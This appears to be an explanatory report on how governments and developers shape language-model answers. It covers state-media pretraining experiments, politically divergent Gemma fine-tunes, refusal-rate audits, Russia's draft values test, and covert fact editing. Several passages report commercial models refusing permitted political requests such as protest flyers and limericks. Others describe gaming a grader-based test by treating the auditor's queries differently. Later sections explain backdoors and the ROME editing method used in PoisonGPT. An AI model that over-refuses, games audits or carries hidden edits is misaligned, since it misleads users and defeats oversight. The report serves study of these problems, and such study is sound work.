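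A win means only that one answer was more favorable than another, so an 80 percent win rate could reflect many tiny changes, but the sample answers suggest larger ones. Once the copies had been trained on 64,000 examples, the team asked whether China is an autocracy. The baseline and the copy trained on web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no, and described China as a democratic country that "fully reflects people's democracy". The web pages also did harm, since on another question the answer from the copy trained on them was that China's local elections were fair and that the country had a multi-party system.

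The model may have read fewer than 6,400 whole articles by the first checkpoint. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, on the project's website, calls the examples documents. But the run used 64,000 examples and the scripted collection held only 41,517 articles, so some articles must have been repeated or split across examples. Each example could hold at most 512 tokens (word fragments), and many newspaper articles are longer than that.

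The result held when the team used a smaller LoRA, when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, and when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open-weight model. Answers about other countries changed much less. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text. It was weaker in English, so an auditor who tested such a model only in English would underestimate the change, as with the updated version of DeepSeek-R1.

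The effect is probably larger than it would be in a commercial model, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to balance the state news and was trained on that news last, when examples tend to have the most influence. The effect also shrank when the team translated the question-answering instructions into Chinese, so later fine-tuning can reduce it. Waight and colleagues therefore say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. It resembles a ministry's retraining much more closely, because a ministry that downloads a finished model would also add its own material last.

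### What the training costs

A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights. With 6,400 examples of at most 512 tokens, D is at most 3.3 million. This gives

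C ≈ 6 × 13 billion × 3.3 million ≈ 2.6 × 10^17 operations.

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 11 minutes to train on the first 6,400 examples, and an hour and three-quarters for all 64,000. LoRA reduces the work by up to a third because the original weights need no adjusting. But the team picked a model that would fit on a single Nvidia A100, an older chip that cannot reach that speed. At half its theoretical maximum, an A100 would take about 27 minutes for the first 6,400 examples without the saving from LoRA. Such chips rent for a few dollars an hour, so the computing would cost a few dollars on either chip.

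The estimate leaves out most of the real cost, including the question-answering step, failed runs, staff, testing, and the hardware that would serve the model to the public. It also leaves out preparing the text. The researchers had to identify scripted articles in a collection of about 10 million, but a government that wrote the scripts already has them. The largest omission is the original training, which Meta paid for. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 600,000 times as many as the first checkpoint needed. A change like this would therefore fall far below any legal threshold for modified models that is based on computing power.

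The estimate grows in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses for each token. A model that used a hundred times as many would need about 18 chip-hours on the same type of chip, spread over many chips because it would not fit on one. It is unknown whether 6,400 examples would shift such a model as far. The largest model in these training experiments had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

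### State media in ordinary training data

The other five studies in the *Nature* paper look for signs that this already happens without anyone retraining a model. In the first, the team searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for passages that also appeared in scripted news or in Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. Most matching pages shared some passages with state text rather than reprinting it in full. Only 12 percent came from known government or news sites, which means much of the wording had spread elsewhere on the web.

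*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts state media by web address instead. Its dataset, released in October, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another public collection of training data. State media make up only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages by this method. The two figures are compatible, because 12 percent of 1.64 percent is also about 0.2 percent. A developer who removed state outlets by address would probably miss most of the copied wording.

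State outlets supply a far larger share of FineWeb's pages in smaller languages, including 17.8 percent in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, as public broadcasters often are, and independent outlets supply all of the 7.7 percent in Norwegian Nynorsk. In Serbian written in Latin script, state-controlled outlets account for more than 95 percent of the state media pages.

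Among the dataset's English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. State media remained rare, at 0.19 percent of all English pages in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent jump to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of controlled pages changed far less, so the rise mostly reflects the loss of independent pages. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and it counts the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

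State text appears in public collections, but companies may not have trained on it. To check, Waight and colleagues gave closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state media and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The team found no sign that the state phrases were easier to guess, so the models had probably seen them in training.

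The team next tested whether models answer the same question more favorably to China's government in Chinese than in English, as would be expected if Chinese training text carries a pro-government slant. They asked the closed model GPT-3.5 about China in both languages, then translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each was originally written in. Nine research assistants picked the answer originally written in Chinese as more favorable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. With an AI model as judge, the figures for China were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o, 68.8 for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher figure, so greater ability did not remove the slant.

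The pattern also appeared in questions from real users, including 822 from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations. The team estimates that only 1.7 percent of the archive's Chinese-language conversations concerned Chinese politics. Users wanted an answer or opinion in about 30 percent of those. In nearly half, they wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer can end up in a text that someone else reads.

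The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language, so each country's media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The team used 4,941 prompts to ask four closed models about each country in its own language and in English. The answer in the country's own language was more often the friendlier of the two when the country's press was less free. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it was friendlier 75 percent of the time for countries with the worst press freedom and 54 percent for those with the best, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

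This last study is correlational. Countries with less press freedom also differ in wealth, political culture and how much text their languages have online. The team ruled out one alternative by asking the models about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear there, so the models were not simply more polite in some languages. The experiments comparing Chinese and English establish that the language of the question changes the answer, but state media are only one possible reason. Chinese speakers who have never read a scripted article may also write more warmly about China. Only the Llama 2 experiment changed the training text. As the researchers wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, none of the studies could prove the claim alone.

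The researchers believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. A developer's own choices can have a stronger effect. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99 percent of the prompts.

State media articles can also influence a model's answers through retrieval, as can web pages planted by the pro-Russian Pravda network. Li and colleagues had four models, two of them open-weight, answer questions about 251 disputed territories using state media articles. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, as expected, since Wikipedia also supplied the reference answers. The models' answers differed most between languages when the models read the English-language articles that a claimant's state media write for foreigners. For the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and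 Command-R, the measure of bias between claimants' languages more than doubled. Drawing on the state media of all claimants made the answers more consistent but no more accurate.

### Four versions of Gemma 3

If training on 6,400 pieces of Chinese state news makes a model friendlier to China, a model adapted for Ukrainians might take Ukraine's side. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested this in June with four open-weight models: Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 12B and three versions that others had fine-tuned from it. Lapa and MamayLM, the latter from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, are for Ukrainian users, and Saiga is for Russian users.

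The audit covered ten Russian narratives about the war, such as the claims that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, that the 2013–14 Euromaidan protests were an American coup, and that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each, the model had to divide 100 percent between the Russian claim and the internationally documented account. The researchers wrote the prompts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. A structured version first had the model act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments on each side, while a conversational version asked only for a short summary of each side. The researchers used no system prompt or filter, so the differences between models came from the weights.

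The gaps were widest in Russian with structured prompts:

| Model | Adapted for | Average probability given to the documented account |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | no particular country | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

Lapa gave the Russian claim the higher probability on six of the ten narratives. On the claim about a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the documented account 30 percent, while Saiga gave it 95 percent. The two models listed similar facts, but Saiga described the Russian arguments as propaganda and Lapa treated them as a legitimate historical position. Lapa was also below the four-model average in English and Ukrainian, but by a smaller margin.

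Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but the result for MamayLM makes it less paradoxical. Two models adapted for Ukrainian came out at opposite ends of the table, and one of them did as well as the Russian model. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that Ukrainian adaptation weakens models in general, but strong reason not to infer a model's politics from the language named in its description.

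The percentages may not match the slant that reaches users, because a citizen who asks an ordinary question reads the text and never sees a score. Asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was significantly stronger, then gave it 35 percent. In the conversational version, it gave the same position 75 percent. MamayLM also lost its advantage in Russian in conversation, scoring roughly the average of the four models. All the models share one base and were tested on only ten narratives, which also limits the results.

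The researchers suggest that Lapa learned mainly from literary and everyday Ukrainian, and that Saiga's Russian text may have included journalism that rebuts these claims. This is a guess, because they did not examine either model's training data. They also suggest that Lapa falls back on what Gemma had already learned from Russian text. But Gemma itself averaged 70 percent on the same questions, so something in Lapa's fine-tuning must also have lowered its score.

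### Political content and language adaptation

The two findings are compatible because the training had different aims. Waight and colleagues selected text for its political content. Scripted articles repeat a government's claims in standard phrases, and a model that learns to predict them learns the claims too. A developer who adapts a model to Ukrainian or Russian mainly wants it to write the language well. The training text may include fiction, translated instructions, or Russian claims quoted to refute them, or it may contain very little politics. Training on such a mixture can move political answers in either direction, or weaken something the base model had learned, without anyone intending it.

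The Llama 2 experiment shows this contrast on a small scale. All three copies were trained on Chinese text, but after 64,000 examples the copy trained on general web pages still called China an autocracy, while the copy trained on scripted news denied that it was one. A closer test would train one copy of Gemma on political news from one government and another on unpolitical text in the same language, then ask both copies both sets of questions. Neither team did this. The two teams also used different measures, since one compared how favorable the model's open-ended answers were and the other required the model to answer with a percentage.

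Adapting a model to a country does not guarantee accurate answers, so a government that wants them needs to test the adapted version against its base model in every language that citizens use. Answers about some facts may be more stable than others. All four Gemma models gave the documented account of Crimea's annexation exactly 75 percent of the time in Russian with structured prompts, and Lapa never gave the documented account of the Bucha killings less than 60 percent of the time. Kamińska and Klynina think that the large body of legal and forensic documents on these events kept the answers stable. If so, the riskiest topics for an explanatory model are those where a state narrative has few well-documented alternatives, which probably include much of a small country's domestic politics.

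### Refusals that no deployer asked for

Models that no government has retrained can also be slanted. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives the figures from the Board's test of ten commercial models, which it ran from Australia and published in July. The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It wrote all its requests in English and collected 13,524 responses.

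For two of the seven kinds of request, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of places. They refused nearly all requests involving violence.

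The averages also hide large differences between models. For eight of the ten, refusals of flyers and limericks were as follows:

| Model | Weights | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 7% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | open | 4% | 30% |
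| GPT-5.2 | closed | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | closed | 0% | 0% |

Two models from Google behaved in opposite ways, so training on the web does not make the gap unavoidable. One possible cause is that the models learned the restrictions from text about these countries. For example, discussion of the Thai king often includes a warning about the law, and Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to write a flyer against him cited that law. But a model's explanation of its refusal is poor evidence of the cause, as the Board warns. For example, some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses stated that it could not criticise any political leader, but it wrote every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump.

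Safety training is at least as plausible an explanation. A protest flyer can put someone in Saudi Arabia in prison, and a model trained to avoid harm may refuse to write one for that reason, even when the user is in Australia. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with this. A general wariness of disputed subjects would explain why Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other permissive places. Models may also know less about Cambodia's king than about Trump, or a developer could have deliberately restricted some subjects. With only five places in each group, the test cannot separate these explanations.

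The results do not support admiration for authoritarian governments as an explanation. When the models gave opinions, they advised supporting the permissive governments more often than the restrictive ones. They also more often advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, but usually because of the danger to the protester.

The test is only partly relevant to an explanatory model, since few citizens will ask a ministry's chatbot for a protest flyer. But the Board switched off the cloud companies' content filters and used a system prompt that told the models to follow instructions, so the gaps for Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models probably come from their weights. A ministry that downloaded one of these models would probably get the same gap, even if it changed nothing and had no wish to protect any government from criticism.

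## Russia's test of AI models for national values

A government that wants particular answers from language models can write a test and reward companies whose models pass, instead of training models itself. Russia is preparing to do this under Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026. The law offers benefits for AI models that conform to Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Its general provisions took effect on 1 September. The rules for the test are still a draft, which the government plans to apply from 1 March 2027.

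### What the law requires and offers

In March 2026 the government published a bill to regulate AI as a whole. Lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the government criticised it, as Kuteynikov and Popovets recount in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026). By June a narrower bill had replaced it.

The final law covers "large foundation models", which can serve many tasks, can support other software and have at least one billion parameters. This threshold is low. Llama 2 13B, the model that researchers retrained on Chinese state news, has thirteen times as many parameters and still fits on one older chip. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a guide from a Russian law firm, notes that a company that develops an existing model further may also count as its developer.

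A company can apply for its model to have one of two statuses, "sovereign" or "national". Either way, Russian public bodies or a Russian citizen without a second citizenship must control more than half the votes in the company. The company must generate the model's answers and store its data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the model must pass the values test. For sovereign status, a Russian company must also carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may start from foreign components, including another model, if they are openly licensed, but the Russian company must still determine and change the model's essential characteristics, such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters.

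On 27 November the Ministry of Digital Development proposed another condition for national models. The company would have to be free to train the model further and change its functions and properties, according to Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). A company could meet this condition with a downloaded open-weight model, but not with a rented closed one.

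Holders of either status may train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is public and has no technical barrier to access. They also get priority for state support and access to government data, except personal data and legally protected secrets. The most valuable benefit may be a reserved market. The government can decide where only sovereign or national models may operate, although systems that already use other models will be exempt until 1 September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia, the legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026).

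The test is voluntary, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), and passing it gives access to support that includes state procurement. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) adds that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties for breaking the law. But Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS, which lead Russian model development, all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, so they would find it hard to ignore a test the state wants them to take. If the government allows only approved models in its own services, every official chatbot that explains Russian law or history will eventually run on a model that passed.

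### Chinese weights in Russian models

Most of the leading Russian models are built on Chinese ones. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the companies' own technical posts and download pages, report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. T-Bank built its T-Pro and T-Lite models on successive generations of Qwen, and MTS AI did the same with Cotype. The origin of YandexGPT 5 Pro does not establish what Yandex used to build the model behind Alice AI, its newer chatbot.

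The exception is Sber, the state-controlled savings bank, which says on the download page for a 702-billion-parameter preview of GigaChat 3 that it trains the model from scratch. Its engineers say the architecture is modelled on DeepSeek's, and the latest version borrows a component from Qwen. An architecture is the arrangement of a model's calculations and does not include the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Copying an architecture therefore does not bring in a foreign model's political answers, whereas starting from Qwen's weights can.

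This difference probably decides who can get which status. In June, shortly before the government submitted the bill to parliament, Antipov's (2026) *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* matched Sber with the sovereign status and Yandex with the national one. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* concludes that most Russian models could hardly qualify as sovereign. Pepeliaev Group's list has no requirement about the origin of the chips, which are also foreign.

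A Russian company that retrains Qwen may keep some of the model's Chinese framing, as Japanese companies did with some of the Chinese models they adapted. A test of Russian values would detect that framing only on subjects where the two governments disagree. For example, a question about Taiwan would probably not reveal it, because Russia also regards Taiwan as part of China.

### The draft rules, step by step

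The ministry's plans changed during the autumn. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, report that in August it was working on the procedure with the FSB, Russia's security service, and the agency for technical security and export control. Under that plan, companies would have disclosed their filtering mechanisms as well as the model's architecture. Several accredited laboratories would have tested the model's answers and tried to get around its safeguards.

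By 30 November the only laboratory was the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which had funding from the federal budget. The independent television channel TV Rain (Дождь) found the draft on the government's portal for proposed regulations and summarised its terms in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026).

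| Step | What the draft provides | What reports on it leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | architecture, number of parameters, proof that the servers are in Russia | whether the company must also disclose its base model, system prompt and filters |
| Access | unlimited use of the model's programming interface (API) by the institute | how long this access lasts, and whether an updated model needs a new test |
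| Questions | test tasks and reference data | the questions, how many there are, and who writes the reference answers |
| Scoring | a check of the answers against the reference data, partly by grader models | which models do the grading, the pass mark, the score for a refusal, and any right of appeal |
| Publication | the tasks change and appear in public no more than once a year | whether the reference answers appear too |

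API access lets the institute ask as many questions as it likes but does not give it the weights. The institute therefore tests the whole service, including the system prompt and any filter. It sees the same kind of text as a citizen does and cannot tell which part of the service produced it. The company could probably also recognise the institute's account and treat its questions differently from everyone else's.

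Grader models make a large test practical. A grader is a language model that scores an answer, given the question and usually a reference answer. Suppose the institute had 20,000 questions and asked each one ten times. A person reading one answer a minute would need about 83 forty-hour weeks to read all 200,000 answers. A grader could finish much sooner, but it would reproduce any error or slant in the reference answers and might add errors or slant of its own.

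A good result does not guarantee a status. The institute first issues an expert opinion, and the company then applies to the ministry. The ministry checks the documents and sends them to the security bodies for approval. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a register that it plans to make public. The ministry calls the institute independent, but the government controls every later stage.

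### How a reference answer becomes a training target

No one has published the test questions, but suppose one is "Why did Viktor Yanukovych stop being president of Ukraine in February 2014?" Russia's government calls the events in Kyiv a coup. A fuller answer would include the mass protests, the killing of protesters, Yanukovych's departure from the capital and parliament's vote to remove him. It would also mention that the vote did not follow the constitution's impeachment procedure, and that Russia and Ukraine disagree about what to call the result.

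Suppose the reference answer is that an unconstitutional coup overthrew him. The grader gives 1 point to an answer that agrees, 0.4 to one that describes the events and attributes the word "coup" to Russia, and 0 to one that denies there was a coup. The company tries the question 100 times on its own model and gets 20 answers that agree, 70 that attribute and 10 that deny. The average score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.48.

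If the pass mark is 0.8, removing the denials will not be enough. Let *x* be the share of answers that agree, with all the others attributing the claim. To pass, the company needs

*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) ≥ 0.8,

so *x* must be at least two-thirds. The share of users who learn only that there was a coup would have to rise from 20 percent to 67 percent or more.

The company can achieve this with ordinary fine-tuning, using a grader of its own to score answers by their closeness to the reference answer *y*\*. In symbols, for a model with weights θ, a question *q* and a grader *r*, the company raises

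J(θ) = E[ *r*(*y*, *y*\*) ], where *y* is drawn from p_θ(*y* | *q*).

The company does not need to know the exact questions. In one experiment, training a small Chinese model on 30 stock answers about Taiwan changed its answers to nearly all new questions on that subject. Training a model on a few official answers about the events of 2014 could likewise change its answers to questions about Crimea that the institute never asks.

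It could also pass more easily, with a sentence in the system prompt or a filter that inserts a prepared text. If refusals counted as passes, it could block the subject. The Russian assistants GigaChat and Alice AI already refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin, according to the researcher Anna Ryzhova, interviewed in Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026).

Whether the test slants a model depends mostly on the reference answers and the scoring. If the institute gave full marks to the answer that described the events and attributed the disputed word, the same method would push companies to train their models toward that answer.

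### China's measures and question banks

China's Provisional Administrative Measures of August 2023 apply to services that generate text and images. They require "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or government authority, or that harms "the nation's image". To apply these rules, the regulator reportedly has each company prepare the bank of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions that Ball and Hackemann describe, along with prompts that the model must refuse. The state also supplies training material. For example, the *People's Daily* was developing a "mainstream values corpus" for domestic models.

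A Chinese company therefore has to guess what the regulator would object to, and the safest choice is a model that refuses too much. This may be one reason models such as DeepSeek-R1 refuse questions and use stock phrases. Under Russia's draft, the test would come with reference answers, so developers would have less to guess, but the state would have more direct influence over how models word their answers. Russia's test also applies only to models submitted for a status, while China's rules bind all companies that offer such services to the public.

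Publishing the tasks would be better than keeping them secret, because outsiders could give them to T-Pro, which anyone can download, and to the Qwen model it is built on, and see which answers T-Bank's training had changed. But companies could also train on the published tasks, so a high score on them would be weak evidence about a model's other answers. The draft also limits how often tasks can be published but sets no minimum.

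### The governments' case

Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026) reports that the ministry expects the regulation to make AI services safer for citizens and businesses and to help domestic technology develop. The ministry helps fund Life.ru. TV Rain reported a more political argument from Putin, who said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests them to other people. He concluded that Russia must control the behavior of its own models. He has also said that Russia should not depend on an external "off switch".

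Evidence supports both concerns. Training on Chinese state news made Llama 2's answers more favorable to China's government, and readers would have had no obvious sign of the change. The American order that made Anthropic disable two models in June showed that foreign users can lose access to a closed model overnight. China's rules are based on a similar concern for national unity and social stability.

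Every developer has to choose some values. Anthropic, for instance, chose to train Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth. Ball and Hackemann, who criticize censorship, agree that the methods for aligning a model don't ensure that its purpose is good. The outcome depends on who decides what the model should do.

But Putin's argument applies equally to Qwen. If training can give a model hidden values, a "national" model built on Chinese weights may carry Chinese values, and the draft law allows such models. A government worried mainly about hidden foreign influence would want to compare the adapted model with its base and publish the differences, but reports on the draft mention no such step.

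Other officials have stated the aim more explicitly. Alexander Zhuravsky, a deputy head of the presidential office for public projects, said that Russia needs models oriented toward traditional values, according to Ведомости's *В АП призвали развивать ИИ-модели с традиционными ценностями* (2026). On 2 December the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that the state needs to quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. Meduza reported that, by his count, more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

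### The critics' case

Kuteynikov and Popovets argue that the law does more to support and control AI developers than to manage the risks of AI. The companies gain money, data and perhaps protected markets, and in return they accept conditions on ownership, data and their models' answers. This criticism fits the final text, which places its strictest requirements on the companies that want its benefits.

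T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* goes further and describes the central issue as control over what users ask and what machines answer. However, it was written about the earlier bill, much of which parliament dropped. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* calls the Russian approach an instrument for imposing state ideology and propaganda. The organisation is Ukrainian and has an obvious stake, but Rapoport's remarks support its reading of the motive. His remarks are weaker evidence about the test itself, since he was speaking to political consultants and not presenting the draft.

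Another objection is commercial. An expert interviewed for BFM.ru's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) expects bureaucratic obstacles to slow the development of Russian models. Small companies will probably suffer most, and parliament rejected an amendment that would have given them a simpler route to national status. Delay would be especially harmful because Russian models are already behind. Kuteynikov and Popovets place the Qwen-based ones well outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards.

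The effects may extend beyond Russia, because it hopes to sell its models to friendly governments. According to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the law does not specify whether such a buyer would get a copy that it can run and modify, or only access to a service in Russia. A foreign ministry with a copy could at least test the weights and retrain them, but if it had only access, a Russian company might continue to control the filters and updates.

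### Legality, culture or agreement with the state

Officials have given different descriptions of what the test measures, and these would require different test questions. The law refers to Russian legislation and traditional values, while the ministry's summary refers to legislation and "cultural context". Tatyana Matveeva, who heads a presidential office for information technology, spoke of national cultural and spiritual values in Российская газета's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Rapoport spoke of ideology.

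Some questions could test legality without taking a political side, such as how to register a company or appeal a fine, because the statute determines the right answer. But in March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about the armed forces, so an answer about the war in Ukraine that contradicts the official account may count as unlawful. On that subject, a test of legality would reward models for agreeing with the government.

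Culture is just as hard to separate from politics. A benchmark could reasonably test whether a model knows Russian literature, holidays and forms of address, but the ministry plans to base its own on the values listed in a 2022 presidential decree. These include human dignity and mercy, which few people would dispute, but also patriotism and "historical memory". To grade answers on historical memory, the institute must decide which account of history is correct.

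An answer that explains the state's position accurately without adopting it could reveal what the test measures. For the question about Yanukovych, the model could answer that Russia's government calls his removal a coup, give its reasons, and then give Ukraine's. This answer should pass if the test measures knowledge of the state's position, but it would lose marks if the test measures agreement. Outsiders will not be able to tell which one the test measures if the institute publishes its tasks without the reference answers and the scores.

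## Edited facts and hidden triggers that ordinary tests miss

A test like the one Russia plans can only find problems that its questions bring out. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security changed a single historical fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and the model's score on the benchmark the company ran barely changed. A backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, is even harder to find, because a tester can ask the right question without the trigger and get a correct answer.

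### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that downloads their altered version of GPT-J for a history chatbot. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the model wrongly names Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, but it answers the next question correctly.

Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h" in EleutherAI. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not reveal that the model would give false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly admitted what the model was. The false name was the weakest part of the scheme because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so the trick relied on a misspelling. Checking for the developer's signature would also have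 exposed it. But a ministry that runs an edited model on its own website does not need a false name.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on one benchmark, ToxiGen, and found that the models' accuracy differed by 0.1 percent. ToxiGen tests how well a model recognises hateful statements, so it would not have included a question about the moon landing. The result shows that the edit left an unrelated ability intact, but it does not show that a history test would have missed the edit. Mithril was also developing a product to certify where models come from, so it stood to benefit from an alarming result.

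A history test could easily have missed the edit too. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, including the one about the moon, and the original model gets 60 percent right. The edit lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, but the choice of questions alone makes the score uncertain by about half a point either way, roughly fifty times the effect of the edit. An auditor who compared the two models answer by answer would see the difference, but only if the benchmark included that question.

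### How ROME changes one fact

Mithril used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where a model stores facts. They scrambled a subject's name as the model read it, then restored the model's internal state at single points to see which ones brought back the right answer. The most important points were in the middle layers, as the model processed the last part of the name.

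Meng and colleagues therefore treat one weight matrix *W* in such a layer as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying it by the matrix gives a value, *v* = *Wk*, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. To change a fact, the method works out the subject's key *k*\* and searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model predict the new answer. It then adds a correction to the matrix:

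*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the team estimated from Wikipedia. The correction is the product of one column of numbers and one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the value moves by

(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

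The fraction measures how much the two keys have in common. For most subjects it is close to zero, and the model's answer stays the same. If it is a tenth, the value moves by a tenth of the full change. Closely related subjects are therefore the most likely to be affected.

The team tested this on GPT-J with 2,000 false statements. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9 percent of cases, and in 99.1 percent when they rephrased the question. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the unedited model preferred the true answer 83.0 percent of the time and the edited model 78.9 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer implanted every false statement, but the model then preferred the true answer for neighbouring subjects only 10.3 percent of the time.

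ROME changes a fact in only one direction, and an auditor can use this weakness. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A model edited to name Gagarin as the first man on the moon might therefore still answer correctly when asked what Neil Armstrong is famous for.

### Side effects and traces of an edit

Later research found more side effects than Mithril's single benchmark could show. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that edits often fail to update related facts consistently and that the unintended consequences grow with the number of edits. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes earlier work in which placing text related to an edit in an unrelated prompt pulled the answer toward the edited one. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), researchers tested five models and three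 editing methods and found that injecting a single biased sentence could make answers on unrelated subjects more biased.

Models also often learn edited facts only superficially. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether a model used an implanted fact when reasoning about related matters, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like genuine knowledge. Direct edits did poorly, but training on many AI-written documents that took the false fact for granted often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A few follow-up questions might therefore expose a false claim about the moon landing, while a false account of a provincial land dispute would probably hold up better because it contradicts much less of what the model has learned.

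Editing methods are also becoming less disruptive. *KLOD* (2026) presents one that keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were before the edit. This helps a ministry update a minister's name, but it equally helps someone hide a change.

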